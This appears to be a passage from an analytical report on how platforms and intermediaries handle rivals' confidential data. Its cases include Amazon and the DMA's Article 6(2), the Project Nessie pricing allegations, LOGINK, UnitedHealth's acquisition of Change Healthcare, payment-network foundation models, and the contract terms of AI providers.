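The EU has since turned much of the promise into law. Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids them from using business users' nonpublic data to compete with those users. The ban covers data from the businesses' customers, such as clicks and searches, and data from services that support the platform, which should include Amazon's warehousing and delivery. The rule has applied to Amazon's marketplace since March 2024 and has no expiry date. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking it.

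Article 6(2) covers aggregated data as well as figures for a single business, so it would apply to a report like the one on Fortem's organiser even though that report technically covered two sellers. It should also stop Amazon's retail business from using a forecasting model trained on merchants' confidential sales data to decide what to stock. Amazon can still use the data to run the marketplace, for example to decide how many workers a warehouse needs.

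Enforcing this boundary will be hard. A warehouse forecast and a retail forecast may use similar software, and outsiders cannot tell which data led Amazon to launch a product. Amazon can also copy a successful lamp using only its public price, reviews and sales rank. The ban removes an information advantage but does not stop Amazon from entering merchants' markets.

### Does Amazon's entry hurt sellers?

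In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Zhu and Liu followed products that independent merchants sold on Amazon. Within ten months Amazon had begun selling 3 percent of them itself, and it was more likely to choose those with high sales and good reviews. For the products Amazon chose, shipping became cheaper and demand rose. But small merchants who had to compete with Amazon then appeared less willing to expand on the platform, which fits the concern that merchants will take fewer risks.

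*Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (2022), by Crawford, Courthoud and colleagues, reached a conclusion more favourable to Amazon. It studied home and kitchen products in Germany from 2016 to 2021 and found no systematic harm from Amazon's entry. Amazon seemed to be trying to make those products attractive to customers more than to take over merchants' business.

Neither study isolates the effect of nonpublic data, since Amazon could have picked most successful products from public information. Comparisons of existing products also miss products that merchants decided not to launch. Suppose a new gadget costs $50,000 to develop and has a one in five chance of earning $400,000. Its expected earnings are $80,000, so it is worth trying. If the merchant expects Amazon to enter after any success and take half the earnings, the expected earnings fall to $40,000, less than the development cost,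 and the merchant doesn't develop the gadget. Amazon's entry may make successful products cheaper, but customers also lose a product they don't know about.

A better test would compare merchants' product launches in the EU before and after March 2024 with launches in countries that have no such ban. A relative rise in EU launches, especially in categories where Amazon often competes, would suggest that Amazon's use of the data had discouraged merchants from launching products. Researchers would have to allow for the 2022 commitments, which took effect earlier.

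### Project Nessie

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023 over its treatment of sellers and customers. Part of the case concerns an algorithm that Amazon called Project Nessie. The FTC says the algorithm identified products whose prices other online stores were likely to raise if Amazon did, according to Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*. Amazon allegedly raised those prices, kept them high if the other stores followed, and earned more than $1 billion by doing so.

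An example shows why the prediction is valuable. Amazon buys a toy for $15 and sells 100 a day at $20, for a daily profit of $500. It raises the price to $22 and waits two days to see what other stores do. During those two days it sells only 50 a day and earns $350 a day, so the test costs $300. If the other stores don't raise their prices too, Amazon goes back to $20. If they do, it sells 95 a day and earns $665, which is $165 a day more than before, or $1,320 more over the next eight days.

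The increase is profitable on average only if the chance that rivals follow is above 300/1,320, or about 23 percent. If rivals follow on 15 percent of all toys, raising prices on randomly chosen toys loses about $100 per toy. If they follow on 60 percent of the toys an algorithm picks, Amazon gains about $490 per toy. These numbers are invented, but they show that Amazon could profit from forecasting its rivals' behaviour better, without any agreement with them. Many online stores match competitors' prices automatically, which would make their responses easier to predict.

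Amazon says the FTC grossly mischaracterises Nessie, and that the tool was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. By Amazon's account, Nessie ran on some products for a few years, did not work as intended, and was scrapped. Amazon also says the lawsuit confuses "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and fails to identify harm to consumers. Amazon's explanation of Nessie is possible, because two stores trying to undercut each other can push a price below cost. It would be more persuasive if most of the increases had started from below-cost prices, which the trial could establish.

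Nessie is a different problem from the use of sellers' data. Other stores' prices are public, and Nessie, as the FTC publicly describes it, didn't need confidential information from Amazon's merchants. A rule like Article 6(2) might therefore not apply to such an algorithm. Nessie also differs from the simulated sellers that learned to punish price cuts, because it allegedly looked for rivals who would follow an increase, so Amazon could raise prices first, one product at a time.

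No court has decided whether the FTC's account is right. New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their own claims over Nessie in March 2025, but the FTC's claim continued. A judge will decide the case without a jury, according to MLex's *Amazon loses bid to keep October 2026 trial date*. The trial has been postponed again, to March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*. It may be delayed further, because a California judge called the planned January start of another Amazon trial unrealistic. Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether a delay in that trial should also delay the federal one, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

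### Watching a network and cutting someone off

Governments can also exploit a central position in a network. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes two ways to do this. A state can gather information from the traffic that passes through a hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require the state to have enough legal or political authority over whoever runs the hub.

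Farrell and Newman's main financial example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative through which banks send one another payment instructions. SWIFT doesn't transfer the money itself, but a bank without access has trouble making international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance. Newspapers revealed the secret programme in 2006. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its exports.

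The operator of a hub can watch its users for years because they may not notice. Cutting a user off works only if that user depends on the hub. It is also immediately visible and gives others a reason to build an alternative, as Russia and China have done with their own payment-messaging systems. Amazon can both see a merchant's sales and suspend its account. A merchant who makes 90 percent of its sales on Amazon has far more to fear from suspension than one who makes 10 percent there.

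### What LOGINK collected

LOGINK, officially the National Public Information Platform for Transportation and Logistics, began about 20 years ago as a local government project in Zhejiang province. China's transport ministry later took it over. The platform gathered and exchanged data from customs offices, ports and transport companies, replacing paper forms and manual entry, according to Skai.gr's *Το «υπερόπλο» που εξαφανίστηκε* (2026), a Greek summary of a Reuters investigation. Published accounts of LOGINK do not mention AI.

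In 2010 China agreed to connect LOGINK with similar systems in Japan and South Korea. The Chinese side said a later deal with a Hong Kong logistics platform would provide access to more than 90 percent of the world's ship-tracking data. This access is less alarming than it sounds because large commercial ships already broadcast their positions, and a ship's position doesn't reveal what is in its containers or what the buyer paid.

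US officials feared that LOGINK would collect that kind of information. If a Chinese manufacturer knew that a German competitor was shipping 4,000 pumps a month to Brazil at $300 each, it could offer the Brazilian buyer pumps at $290. Much US military cargo also travels through commercial freight networks. *Супероружие Китая LOGINK исчезло, не успев выстрелить, пишут СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same investigation by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, reported that some officials worried China could track military cargo, including American weapons for Ukraine and Taiwan.

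The concern grew in 2022, when LOGINK joined a data-exchange project run by the International Port Community Systems Association (IPCSA). The move could have doubled the number of foreign ports working with LOGINK, according to IsraelInfo's *Крах цифрового «супероружия»*, which draws on Reuters. That year, a US congressional commission published a report on the risks. In late 2023 Congress barred the Pentagon from contracting with organisations linked to LOGINK and told officials to discourage allies from using the platform. The State Department says the US has also banned LOGINK from critical port infrastructure.

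### What LOGINK's partners actually shared

Foreign partners describe much more limited data sharing. IsraelInfo reports that Japanese and South Korean officials said their exchange with China covered when ships arrived and left and whether cargo had been loaded, but not what the cargo was. A LOGINK representative told US trade officials in 2024 that the system could not collect confidential commercial information or continuously track international cargo. LOGINK has an interest in denying this, but the Japanese and South Korean accounts support the denial for their part of the network.

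Those accounts don't show what LOGINK could see inside China, where it had access to customs and port data. A foreign company shipping through Shanghai might have revealed much more to the Chinese authorities than one shipping through Tokyo. But China could get customs declarations at its own ports without LOGINK, since importers and exporters have to file them. The platform's special value to China would have come from foreign ports, and little cooperation with them materialised. Portugal's port of Sines said that a 2017 agreement had produced no practical results. Portbase, which runs the data system used by the port of Rotterdam, never got beyond consultations and dropped the idea after questions from the Dutch authorities in 2022.

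LOGINK has largely disappeared from international shipping. IPCSA ended LOGINK's membership in 2024 after it stopped paying its fees, and their joint project is frozen. When a Reuters reporter visited LOGINK's operations centre in Wenzhou in September 2026, the lights were off and the cables were gone. The operator was also facing lawsuits over unpaid bills.

Randall Schriver, who chairs the congressional commission, credits American "naming and shaming" of LOGINK's users. The pressure probably helped in Europe, where partners withdrew as governments began asking questions. It explains events in Asia less well, because China itself cancelled a regular meeting with Japan and South Korea in March 2024, citing internal circumstances, and Japan later lost access to LOGINK without explanation. Financial trouble or a change of priorities in Beijing may have mattered as much as American pressure.

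Japan's lost connection is the closest known example of a cutoff from LOGINK. It seems to have done little damage, because the exchange carried only basic ship information, which Japanese ports did not need to operate. A port that had run its customs clearance through LOGINK would have been much more vulnerable. LOGINK's ability to gather some shipping data is well documented, but there is no public record of it passing a company's secrets to a Chinese rival or stopping a competitor's cargo.

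### What AI does in logistics in 2026

AI systems in freight now book and reroute shipments, in addition to forecasting demand and delays. C.H. Robinson, a large US freight broker, says its Lean AI Planner manages 92 percent of its fourth-party logistics shipments without human help, according to PYMNTS's *How AI Erased a $184 Billion Supply Chain Blind Spot*. In fourth-party logistics, one company runs a customer's entire shipping operation and manages the other transport companies involved. The planner uses hundreds of connected AI agents to make decisions about shipments by truck, ship, air and rail.

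A second system, launched in June 2026, examines a customer's whole supply chain in under half an hour, where older methods took four weeks. One customer combined its shipments into one a week and cut its loads by 17 percent across 20 locations, saving more than $1 million a year. Another arranged for one pickup to serve three destinations and cut its costs by 40 percent. The company chose to publicise these early successes, so the typical customer may save less.

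C.H. Robinson built the system by recording what its freight specialists knew and continuously feeding it to the model. Hayek thought no central planner could gather such knowledge, citing the example of a shipper who makes a living filling steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full. Other uses are more modest. In a Singapore pilot by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, planners using AI agents roughly halved the effort they spent reconciling records by hand and cut express-shipping costs by 3 to 5 percent, according to PYMNTS's *AI Helps Global Supply Chains Operate Closer to Real Time*.

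Many of these tools need only one company's data. For example, an agent that combines a manufacturer's deliveries doesn't need data about the manufacturer's competitors. C.H. Robinson serves many shippers in the same industries, but it is unclear how much its agents use one customer's freight data when planning for another.

Other logistics services depend on pooling data from many companies. Project44 and FourKites track freight and use the combined records to predict arrival times. Xeneta collects the freight rates that shippers have negotiated and shows customers how their own rates compare, and DAT does something similar for US trucking. Rate comparisons are closer to Agri Stats than arrival predictions are, because they show what others pay. They can help a shipper bargain for a lower rate, but a transport company with the same figures could see where it charges less than its rivals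 and raise its price.

Amazon also offers its merchants an AI assistant that can plan stock orders and, with permission, carry them out. A merchant who asks it about a new product may reveal the plan months before the first sale. In the EU, Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act should prevent Amazon's retail business from using that conversation to compete with the merchant. Elsewhere, the merchant depends more on Amazon's own rules.

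Rivals can save money by pooling their transport. Suppose two biscuit makers each send a half-full lorry to the same supermarket warehouse every Tuesday. An agent that sees both orders can put them in one lorry. The orders will also reveal if one company suddenly doubles its shipment before a promotion, though neither company needs to know this about the other to share a lorry. The agent could do harm if it used this information to advise the rival, or if it charged more for freight because a shipper was about to run out of stock. Both risks are inferred, and neither has been documented in the AI tools described here.

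A shared view could also keep shippers from overloading the same port. If a strike closes a port, ten shippers might each tell their own agent to send 1,000 containers to the nearest alternative. If that port has room for only 3,000, the other 7,000 will have to wait outside. An agent that sees all ten bookings can divide the containers among several ports, but it also has to decide whose cargo goes first.

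## Payment networks: Change Healthcare, Stripe and the card companies

Payment networks record who pays whom, how much and when. Change Healthcare runs a clearinghouse that handles this information for much of US medicine. It passes claims from hospitals and doctors to competing health insurers and sends back the insurers' decisions. In 2022 the federal government tried to stop UnitedHealth Group, which owns the country's largest health insurer, from buying Change. The court had to decide whether UnitedHealth would use rival insurers' data from the clearinghouse against them. The dispute did not depend on AI, but Stripe, Visa and Mastercard now train AI models on payments made through their own networks.

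### What medical claims reveal about an insurer

Just over half of all commercial medical claims passed through Change's clearinghouse, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022). The government said in its complaint, which the Open Markets Institute quotes, that Change connected 5,550 hospitals, 900,000 physicians and 2,400 insurers.

A claim sent to an insurer includes the patient's employer, the diagnosis, the treatment and the bill. A rival insurer could use it to learn who insures a particular employer and how healthy the workers are. The insurer's response can reveal more, because it can include the insurer's discount, the plan's benefits, the amount paid and the rules applied. With enough of these responses, a rival could reconstruct how the insurer decides what to pay. Current AI could probably do this faster than analysts could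 in 2022, though that is an inference.

Suppose a rival insures two employers with 1,000 workers each. Medical care costs $500 a month per worker at the first and $700 at the second. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might quote both $650, the average cost plus $50. An insurer with the claims data could offer the first employer $550 and leave the second to the rival. The first employer would save money, but the rival would keep only the expensive customer and might have to charge it more. This matters less for the largest employers, since most pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan.

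Change needed "secondary-use rights" to use data for anything other than processing claims. It had these rights for about half of the data in its clearinghouse, or roughly a quarter of all commercial claims. For many of UnitedHealth's main rivals, the share was only 12 to 21 percent. Change removed patients' identities and licensed the data to data companies and life-sciences firms, but not to insurers.

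### The attempt to block the merger

The Justice Department sued in February 2022, together with New York and Minnesota. The $13 billion deal would give UnitedHealth control of a "critical data highway", an official said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues to Block UnitedHealth Group’s Acquisition of Change Healthcare*. The government's main argument about data had four steps:

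1. Optum, UnitedHealth's services business, would gain more of its rivals' claims data and more rights to use it.
2. Optum would share the data, or conclusions drawn from it, with UnitedHealthcare, the insurance business.
3. Rival insurers would expect this and innovate less, because UnitedHealthcare could copy their ideas.
4. Less innovation would mean substantially less competition.

The third step requires only that rivals fear misuse, even if none occurs. The merchant who gives up on a new gadget because Amazon might copy it is reacting to the same kind of fear.

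The government also argued that UnitedHealth would withhold new payment technology from rival insurers. Judge Carl Nichols rejected this partly because the products were still concepts. A separate problem was that Optum and Change were the leading sellers of software that checks claims against an insurer's rules. UnitedHealth had already agreed to sell Change's version for $2.2 billion, and Nichols ordered it to do so.

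In September 2022 the judge ruled for UnitedHealth. He accepted that the merger would give Optum some new data and that UnitedHealth had some incentive to share it, but found that the company had stronger reasons not to.

### How strong were the court's reasons?

Nichols relied first on UnitedHealth's firewalls. Since 2007, UnitedHealth had banned its businesses from passing on competitors' sensitive information. In May 2022, three months after the government sued, UnitedHealth issued a more specific policy for Change that barred UnitedHealthcare from receiving or benefiting from such information and required Optum to store it separately.

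Optum already held data from many of UnitedHealthcare's rivals, and the government could not show a single breach. This is real evidence that Optum's firewall worked, because Optum had both the data and the opportunity to misuse it. The government's experts also hadn't measured how much the merger would add to what Optum could already see. However, the evidence came largely from executives who said they knew of no breach. Firewalls are also worse at stopping conclusions than files, since one employee could tell another that a certain employer's workers are unusually healthy without sending any claims data.

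The second reason was that Optum's contracts generally required it to protect customers' data from UnitedHealthcare and typically let insurers audit the protections. The government pointed to a clause in Change's contracts that allowed any lawful use of data once patients' identities had been removed. Nichols replied that Change had never treated this as permission to tell one insurer about another. A new owner could read the clause differently, although the firewall policy would still apply. Auditors would also find it easier to establish who can open a database than why UnitedHealthcare offered an employer a particular price.

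The strongest reason was probably that Optum would lose business if it betrayed its customers. Outside customers brought it about $63 billion in 2021, some 40 percent of its revenue. Executives testified that a betrayal would put all of that at risk, because customers see Optum as one business. Kevin Murphy, an economist for UnitedHealth, added that the merger would strengthen the incentive not to betray customers, since rival insurers were among Change's largest (The Capitol Forum's *UnitedHealth/Change Healthcare*). The government's economist, Gautam Gowrisankaran, answered that customers would never find out, which Nichols called speculation.

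But the deterrent depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose Optum keeps 7 percent of the $63 billion as profit, about $4.4 billion a year, and would lose half of that profit if customers learned of misuse. If discovery were certain, misuse would cost Optum $2.2 billion a year. If the chance of discovery were 5 percent, the expected cost would be only $110 million a year. The 7 percent, the half and the 5 percent are invented, but the example shows why $63 billion overstates the deterrent.

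Nichols also gave little weight to signs that UnitedHealth wanted the data. Its former chief executive had testified that Change's data rights were the "foundation by which the business case was made". ProPublica reports that Nichols dismissed documents by the consultancy McKinsey as "mere references to data and data rights". He reasoned that companies that work with data would naturally discuss it before a merger. His reasoning is fair, since wanting the data doesn't show that UnitedHealth intended to pass it to UnitedHealthcare.

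Finally, employees of Cigna, Aetna and Anthem testified that the merger would not make their companies innovate less. This badly damaged the government's case, though an employee has little reason to say under oath that the company will compete less hard. A former Cigna employee came closest to supporting the government. She said Cigna would still innovate but would be more careful about where it put its rules for checking claims. Her concern was about software that UnitedHealth had to sell, so the sale dealt with it, but her answer still suggests that a company may change its behaviour when a rival buys its supplier.

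There appears to be no public evidence that UnitedHealthcare has since used Change's data against a rival, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce has made a similar accusation about other data. In September 2026 it sued UnitedHealthcare, which ran the chamber's health-benefits programme, alleging that the company used confidential information from that work to steer small businesses into its own plans (Emerson 2026, *Ohio Chamber sues UnitedHealthcare over alleged effort to poach members*). If the chamber proves this, the case will weaken the argument that fear of losing customers is enough to stop a company from misusing their data.

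### The 2024 cyberattack

In February 2024, criminals from the ALPHV group, also known as BlackCat, broke into Change through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. They spent nine days moving through the network and copying data, then deployed ransomware, CyberInsider reports. Van Alstin reports in *Feds make it official* that UnitedHealth paid a ransom of roughly $22 million to have the stolen data deleted, but a second group then demanded money and the data went on sale.

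Change first told the government that the breach affected more than 500 people. The estimate rose to 100 million, then 190 million, and finally 192.7 million, according to Nixon Peabody (2025). This is the largest known breach of US health data. Change said it knew of no misuse of individuals' information.

The attack also stopped payments. Healthcare Finance News reports that hospitals and doctors could no longer send claims through Change, and that the American Medical Association said some practices faced possible bankruptcy. If a practice that usually collects $300,000 a month and spends $280,000 lost 60 percent of its income, it would collect $120,000 and fall $160,000 short each month. Savings of $320,000 would last two months, even though its patients and insurers had not changed.

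This harm came from the same concentration that worried the Justice Department, even though UnitedHealth had every reason to prevent the attack. A firewall between Optum and UnitedHealthcare could not have stopped it, because the threat came from outside both. The court had found that clearinghouses compete fiercely and that many claims can easily be rerouted. That may be true for one customer with time to prepare, but it was much less true when thousands had to move at once.

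Two shareholders are suing UnitedHealth's leaders on the company's behalf. They allege that the leaders ignored security lapses (Hughes (2026), in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*) and rushed to integrate Change so that nobody could undo the merger (Potter (2026), in *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*).

### How Stripe's model represents a payment

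Stripe processes payments for businesses ranging from one-person shops to more than half of the Fortune 100, and it handled $1.4 trillion in 2024. It has trained a foundation model, a large AI model that can support many tasks, on tens of billions of these payments. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, explained how the model works in The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*.

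The model takes in details of the payment, such as the card, the type of merchant and the internet address, along with the recent activity of the card, device, customer and merchant. It turns all this into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that similar payments have similar vectors. A smaller program can then use the vector to estimate the probability of fraud. Other programs can use it to assess whether a customer's complaint is valid or to work out how to get a genuine payment approved.

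A card's recent history matters most in judging whether a payment is suspicious. For example, a payment in Boston becomes suspicious if the same card has just been used from its owner's home in California and the Boston purchases are unlike anything the owner usually buys.

Pooling data from many merchants helps most with card testing, in which criminals make payments to find out which stolen cards still work. Suppose they test 1,000 cards from 50 banks at 200 shops. On average each bank sees 20 of the payments and each shop sees five, too few to stand out. A network that serves all the shops can see 1,000 payments coming from the same few devices. Stripe is well placed to spot this pattern, because it has already seen 92 percent of the cards that are new to a given merchant.

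Stripe's detection rate for card testing rose from 59 to 97 percent when it first used the model, according to the podcast. Stripe's announcement gives a 64 percent increase in the detection rate for attacks on large businesses, which appears to be the same result, since 97 is 64 percent more than 59. These figures don't show how many legitimate payments the model blocked.

Stripe has since extended its fraud tool, Radar, to other payment methods. If Radar catches a stolen card at one business, it can flag the same device when someone uses it to pay by bank debit or digital wallet elsewhere. Bakouch reports in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that suspected fraud fell by 71 percent over five months for businesses using four such payment services. Radar can also assess payments that merchants process through Stripe's competitors, which could let Stripe see activity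 outside its own network. Forrester warns in *Stripe Sessions 2026* that large companies may prefer a fraud service that isn't tied to one payment processor.

### The models at Visa and Mastercard

Visa processes more than 300 billion transactions a year for over 150 million merchants. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Visa's researchers trained on a sample of about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. The model reads each card's payments in order and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. But it has to choose from more than 100 million merchants, far more than the number of words in a language model's vocabulary. To save computing power during training, the model compares the correct merchant with 1,024 random ones instead of all the others.

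The model named the correct next merchant 14 percent of the time. It scored 111 percent higher at spotting abnormal payments than the system Visa was using. Recommendations of merchants to cardholders based on its vectors were on average 104 percent better than those of a model trained only for that task. Visa does not disclose its measure of abnormal payments, and the tests used past data. In late 2025 the model was not yet in full production.

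A second Visa model, *TransactionGPT* (2025), can generate a series of future transactions. It beat Visa's existing system by 22 percent on a different measure of abnormal payments, so the two results can't be compared directly.

Mastercard announced its own model in March 2026. Flinter (2026), in *Meet Mastercard’s new generative AI model*, says Mastercard has trained it on billions of transactions and plans to use hundreds of billions, along with data on merchants' locations, fraud and loyalty programmes. In tests it was better than current models at recognising rare but legitimate purchases, such as a wedding ring. Mastercard also wants to use it for loyalty schemes, personalisation and data analytics.

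These models may favour companies that are already large. Yeh and colleagues found that their model kept improving with more data, whereas the gains from making it bigger levelled off. A network with more payments can therefore catch more fraud, which attracts more merchants and brings in more payments. A new competitor would lack this payment data even if it copied the software.

### What a network could learn about one merchant

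A payment network can estimate a merchant's sales without AI. If it handles 40 percent of a shop's takings and processes $80,000 for the shop in a week, the shop probably took about $200,000. The network can also see a fall in sales weeks before the shop publishes accounts, if it publishes any. Adding up payments to all the restaurants in a city would show how the city's restaurant sector is doing.

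A foundation model could add forecasts and show which companies compete with each other. Suppose 1,000 regular customers stop visiting a coffee chain, and 600 of them start buying from the same rival. The network can see that those 600 switched, while each chain sees only its own lost or gained customers. A model that predicts where cardholders will shop next could also forecast each chain's sales, even if it is often wrong about individuals, as long as the errors roughly cancel out. These uses are inferences, as the published tests mostly cover abnormal payments, recommendations and predictions for individual cards.

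A card payment usually shows the total but not the goods bought, and it does not show the shop's costs. Jakob Harrison, an executive at the payments company FIS, says that what someone buys is far more valuable than the fact that they paid (PYMNTS's *Payments Execs Say AI Makes the Payment Invisible and the Data Priceless* (2026)). Each network also has no record of cash payments or of payments made through its competitors.

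Mastercard says it removes all personal data before training. That protects shoppers, but the remaining data can still reveal a coffee chain's sales. Visa's model produces a separate vector for each merchant, and these vectors cluster by country and type of business. This is partly expected because the training data include both, but it shows that the model retains information about merchants as well as cardholders.

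Networks already sell some of what they learn. Stripe sells fraud scores, and gives online platforms a prediction of whether a business will owe money for at least 60 days. A platform can protect itself from losses by delaying the business's payouts or holding back a reserve, but a false alarm could leave a healthy business short of cash. Mastercard sells other services on top of processing payments, including data analytics and fraud tools. Its revenue from such services has grown more than twice as fast as its revenue from payments, according to EMARKETER's *Mastercard debuts bespoke genAI model for fraud prevention*.

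Card networks have less reason than Amazon to copy a merchant's products, because they earn money from payments rather than retail. Their incentives are closer to App Annie's, since a forecast of one chain's sales could be worth a lot to its rivals or to investors. If both coffee chains bought the data on switching customers, each could raise its prices with more confidence. The companies don't describe any such use in their accounts of their models.

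### When an AI agent does the buying

In 2026 Stripe expanded its tools for purchases by AI agents, with Meta and Google as partners, and introduced a protocol for very small payments by machines, according to daily.dev. Radar now also estimates whether a payment came from a malicious bot, which is harder than it used to be because customers' own agents are also bots.

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for running shoes under $120. It finds them for $112 at one shop and $109 at another, and buys the cheaper pair. From the role each company plays, one would expect them to see the following:

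| Company | The request | The alternatives | The price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shop that made the sale | Only what the agent passes on | Usually not | Yes |
| Shop that lost the sale | Only what the agent passes on | Usually not | Only its own offer |
| Payment network | Usually not | Usually not | The total paid |

The agent's provider knows that the shopper might have paid $120 and that the first shop lost the sale by $3, while the network knows only that someone spent $109 at the second shop. Over millions of purchases, the provider could learn how much each shop would have to cut its prices to win more sales. Real systems may divide the information differently, for example if an agent sends the full request to several shops to get better offers.

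The provider also gains leverage because, as PYMNTS points out, whoever handles the search can influence which merchant, product, loan and payment method the shopper sees. A company that ran both the agent and the payment service would see both the search and the sale. Maran Nalluswami of the lender Synchrony says no company has won this market yet.

### Supervising payment networks

Central banks mostly oversee payment systems through periodic reports, assessments against standards and meetings with operators. In *AI and the future of payment system oversight*, published by the central banking think tank OMFIF, three payments advisers argue that this is now too slow. They propose that authorities analyse detailed transaction data almost as it arrives, using AI to spot unusual payments, delays and ways one company's failure could spread to others. Their proposal is not a central bank's policy.

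The advisers set conditions for authorities' use of AI. Authorities must be able to explain and audit its findings, trained staff must make the decisions, and someone must keep checking that the models still work. Authorities should also understand their tools well enough not to depend on a vendor. Like Aladdin's critics, the advisers worry about many companies relying on the same few models or suppliers.

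The proposal would let a central bank see data from banks and merchants. Like a national statistics office, the central bank would have no commercial reason to misuse the data, but it would have much more power over the companies it watched than a statistics office has. The collected data would also be another large target for criminals, as Change was. The advisers suggest ways to share warnings without collecting all the data in one place. For instance, a bank could warn others about a device used to try stolen cards without sending them its customers' payment records. But each bank might see too few payments to recognize that the device was suspicious.

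The advisers say little about whether a network might use merchants' data to help those merchants' rivals. A ban on pooling would prevent this but would also let more card testing through. A narrower rule could allow networks to use the data against fraud but forbid them to sell insights about individual merchants. Foundation models make such a rule harder to enforce, because the vectors they produce can help both catch a stolen card and recommend a shop. Other programs can use these vectors without access to the raw transactions, which Yeh and colleagues count as an advantage, so a firewall around the raw transactions would not be enough. A regulator would also have to check where the vectors go.

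## AI providers whose models work inside competing firms

Harvey and Thomson Reuters sell competing AI assistants for lawyers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that both companies built their assistants by fine-tuning OpenAI's models (training them further) on their own legal data. Providers don't usually hand over their models, so customers upload their data to the provider's servers and pay according to how much they use the fine-tuned model. One supplier can therefore hold confidential material from two rivals and see how heavily each one's product is used.

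Companies also give AI models their source code, price lists, supplier bids and plans. A provider that read all this would see far more than Agri Stats or RealPage did, because it would learn the reasons for decisions as well as the figures. In practice, what it can learn depends on how much customer content it can access, which statistics it keeps, whether it trains on customers' data, and whether copies of its model share information.

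### What providers promise about customers' content

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, promises business customers that it will not train models on what they submit or on Claude's answers. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* treat both as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may use them only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties under the contract, and may share them only with staff and advisers who need to know.

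OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 similarly allows the company to use customers' content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to improve its products unless the customer explicitly agrees. A 2026 copy held by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, has the same wording.

These promises restrict what providers do with the content, but providers can still examine some of it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes commercial firms and government propaganda offices using Claude to run networks of fake accounts. Anthropic would have struggled to discover this without looking at what those customers were doing.

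A customer might never find out about a leak, and the standard contract would limit its compensation. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. If a retailer paid Anthropic $200,000 a year and lost $5 million because its pricing plan leaked to a rival, it could recover at most $200,000, as far as the law allows such a cap. OpenAI has a similar cap but lifts it for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which should cover deliberate misuse.

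Consumer accounts have weaker protection. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic may train on what consumers submit unless they opt out. An employee who pastes a price list into a personal account could therefore expose data that the employer's contract would have protected.

### What usage statistics reveal

Anthropic publishes some of its statistics in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February, drawn from its consumer website and its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic says the API sample mostly captures use by businesses. An automated system groups the conversations and describes each group without revealing individual transcripts.

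A provider can learn something about business plans even from these totals. Two kinds of API work had at least doubled their share in three months: sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and automated trading, which included monitoring markets and proposing investments.

By the June report, Anthropic (2026) was sampling conversations daily and could follow changes by the hour. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions.

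The same methods could in principle track an industry. If hotels' requests for help with raising room rates doubled in a week, the provider could anticipate higher rates before guests saw them. Anthropic's published reports don't break usage down by company. But a provider that charges by usage must keep records for each customer, and a sudden jump in a software company's usage might suggest that it is close to releasing a new product.

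The contracts define customer content as inputs and outputs, so it is less clear how they protect counts and totals calculated from that content. A total can expose one company if that company accounts for most of the activity in its category, as happened with Fortem's sales figures on Amazon.

Outsiders can check little of this. Data on real-world AI use is "concentrated in a handful of labs", according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). In a pilot that year, three outside research groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data and gave them only aggregate results.

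### Training, and separate copies of one model

If a provider trained on two rivals' plans, its next model might repeat one company's ideas to the other, even if none of the provider's employees had read them. The ban on training prevents this for business customers who don't opt in. It also rules out the retraining on sellers' results that Cao and Hu's shared-model result requires. A small gap remains because both providers may freely use any feedback that customers send, and a bug report could describe an unreleased product.

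Unless a provider trains its model on customers' data, thousands of copies can work for competing companies without access to one another's work. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change while it answers questions. A copy drafting Ford's bid for steel can't access what another copy read at General Motors unless someone connects them through a shared memory or database. The provider may be in a position to see information from many customers, but each copy normally has access to only one customer's. The copies may still give both carmakers the same advice on prices.

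### When the supplier is also a competitor

Anthropic forbids customers from using its services to build "a competing product or service". This ban could cover more customers as Anthropic sells more kinds of software. OpenAI's rule is narrower and bars customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models. Anthropic can also end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, whereas OpenAI's termination clause allows this only if the customer closes, becomes insolvent or fails to fix a serious breach. Both companies can suspend a customer sooner for breaking their rules.

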